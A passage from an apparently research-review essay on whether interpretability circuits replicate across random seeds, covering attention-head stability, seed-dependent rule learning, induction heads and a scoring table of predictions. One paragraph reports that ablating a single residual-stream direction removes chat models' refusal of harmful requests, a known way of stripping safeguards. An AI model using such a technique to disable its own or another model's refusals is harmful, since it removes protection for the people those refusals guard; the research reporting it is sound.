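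Bali and colleagues suggest that weight decay improves stability by limiting the growth of the weights. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. But large query weights can also concentrate a head's attention on fewer words, and two heads that focus on different words will have less similar attention patterns than two heads that spread their attention widely. Some of the gain from weight decay might therefore come from more diffuse attention, even if the heads' roles are no more consistent. Comparing heads whose attention is equally concentrated under both optimisers could test this.

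Attention patterns show where a head gets information from, but not what it copies or how later layers use it. Having the same pattern is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two heads to play the same role in a circuit on a particular task. Bali and colleagues also removed heads to measure how much each one mattered. Within each layer, a head's stability was only weakly and noisily related to its importance, so researchers can't assume that important heads will be the ones that replicate. Unstable heads tended to matter more in later layers than in earlier ones.

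### Two rules that always agree

The bracket experiment showed that training data can shift which of two rules a network learns. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) studied a similar choice in 26-million-parameter transformers that had to track changing facts.

Each training text lists facts in an artificial language, and some facts change later in the text. In English, a text might say three times that Anna lives in Paris, then once that she lives in Rome, and then ask where she lives. The right answer is Rome. The training texts always repeat the old value and state the new one only once, so a network could find the answer by choosing either the latest city or the one mentioned least often. The two rules give the same answer on every training text, so they have the same loss.

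To tell the rules apart, Liao and Liang changed the second and third mentions of Paris to Rome. This left Rome as the latest city but made Paris the rarest. They checked whether the edit moved the network's probabilities towards the old value, as the rarity rule predicts. The score below is the share of 400 texts in which it did.

They varied how often the old value appeared and how far the last change was from the question, which gave 25 settings. They trained three networks with different seeds in each setting, and all 75 networks were at least 99.9% accurate on ordinary texts.

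| Times the old value appears | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 0.88 |

The averages hide large differences between seeds. In 13 of the 25 settings, the highest and lowest scores differed by more than 0.3. In the most extreme, the three seeds scored 0.10, 0.48 and 0.98. A researcher who trained only the first or the last of these networks would have reached a confident conclusion about the rule, and testing on more texts would have increased that confidence.

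The timing of learning was much more consistent. Early in training, networks copied whichever value stood at a fixed distance from the end of the text, which gave the right answer only some of the time. They stopped doing this sooner when the old value was repeated more often. The networks learned to look up the right fact before step 1,000 with 16 repetitions, and at about step 6,000 with three.

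Liao and Liang conclude that the data determine when a mechanism appears but not which one. We think the data also affect the odds of each mechanism, because the average score roughly doubled as the number of repetitions rose from 3 to 12. We would expect this when two solutions are nearly tied, and it agrees with the bracket experiment. A researcher can use the data to estimate those odds, even if the seed determines which mechanism a particular network learns.

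The score measures only the direction of a change, so it can be extreme even when the effect is small. In one setting with three repetitions, the typical edit lowered the odds of the old value by only about 7% to 11%. In another with 16 repetitions, it multiplied those odds by about four in some texts and ten in others. Some of the disagreement between seeds may therefore come from a weak side effect of the number of repetitions, while the networks share the same main method for finding the latest value. The score also sometimes changed during training. One network learned to look up facts at around step 4,600, but its score didn't switch sides until about step 12,000, with no change in accuracy.

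This set-up would be good for testing whether norm or the LLC predicts which algorithm a network learns. Networks at opposite ends of the scale have the same architecture, training data and accuracy, so one could compare their norms and estimated LLCs directly. If neither measure differed consistently between the two groups, the preferences in our fourth check would not explain why the networks learned different algorithms.

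### Changing the number of induction heads

Changing the training data can also change how many parts of a network carry out a step. In Wang and Murfet's small language models, giving more weight to text with repeated phrases often increased the number of induction heads, which continue a repeated phrase by finding an earlier occurrence and copying what came next.

The step itself remained when the data changed, but a circuit defined as a single head would not have replicated. The result also shows that we can't attribute every difference in circuit size to the seed, because a model trained on more repetitive text may develop more induction heads.

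The comparison of Pythia circuits agrees with this account at a finer level. In the standard copying mechanism, induction heads work with heads that attend to the previous word. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that 85% to 100% of this mechanism appeared in all five conditions. Most of the variation was in other connections, many of them to heads with diffuse attention. The main copying step should therefore be easier to find again than a complete list of connections.

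### Larger models

The largest networks in these seed comparisons have 124 million parameters. Training a much larger model many times is expensive, so the evidence at larger scales comes from models that differ in more than their seed.

He and colleagues tested seven chat models from three families, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Three of them, all Qwen2.5 models, recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. At the 90% threshold, the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed two attention heads for this task, while the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models needed three each, so the number of heads did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

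Some mechanisms recur at a coarse level in models that differ in all these ways. He and colleagues tested whether chat models' learned refusal of harmful requests depends on a single direction in the residual stream. Five of the models refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests. Removing one direction from each lowered the refusal rate to at most 1.4%. Adding a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests.

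A researcher who finds such a direction in one chat model can reasonably look for one in another. However, each model has its own direction, and the experiment doesn't show that the models identify what is harmful in the same way. Many different computations could write their result to a single direction that later layers read.

### Scoring the predictions

None of these results clearly contradicts our table of predictions, but they support it only weakly. Nobody has calculated the cost of the competing solutions in a language model, so the predictions about cost can't yet be tested there.

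| Prediction | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Labels don't match between seeds before alignment | Head numbers in the five Stanford models match about as often as chance | Supported, in a small sample |
| Every seed has the steps that all solutions need | All 30 recurrent networks carry parity forward | Supported, but a short argument already guarantees it |
| Most seeds share a much cheaper solution | Weight decay makes attention patterns more alike | Untested, because the costs are unknown |
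| Seeds divide evenly between solutions that a symmetry of the task exchanges | None of these experiments has such a symmetry | Untested |
| Nearly tied solutions vary by seed, and small changes shift the split | Seeds respond differently to repetition, and the average depends on the data | Supported, but three seeds are too few to show whether they form groups |
| Redundant parts vary in number and place, but the step persists | Parity takes two to four units, and choosing a name takes two or three heads | Supported |
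| A new architecture can reverse the ranking of solutions | No experiment calculates the ranking in two architectures | Untested |
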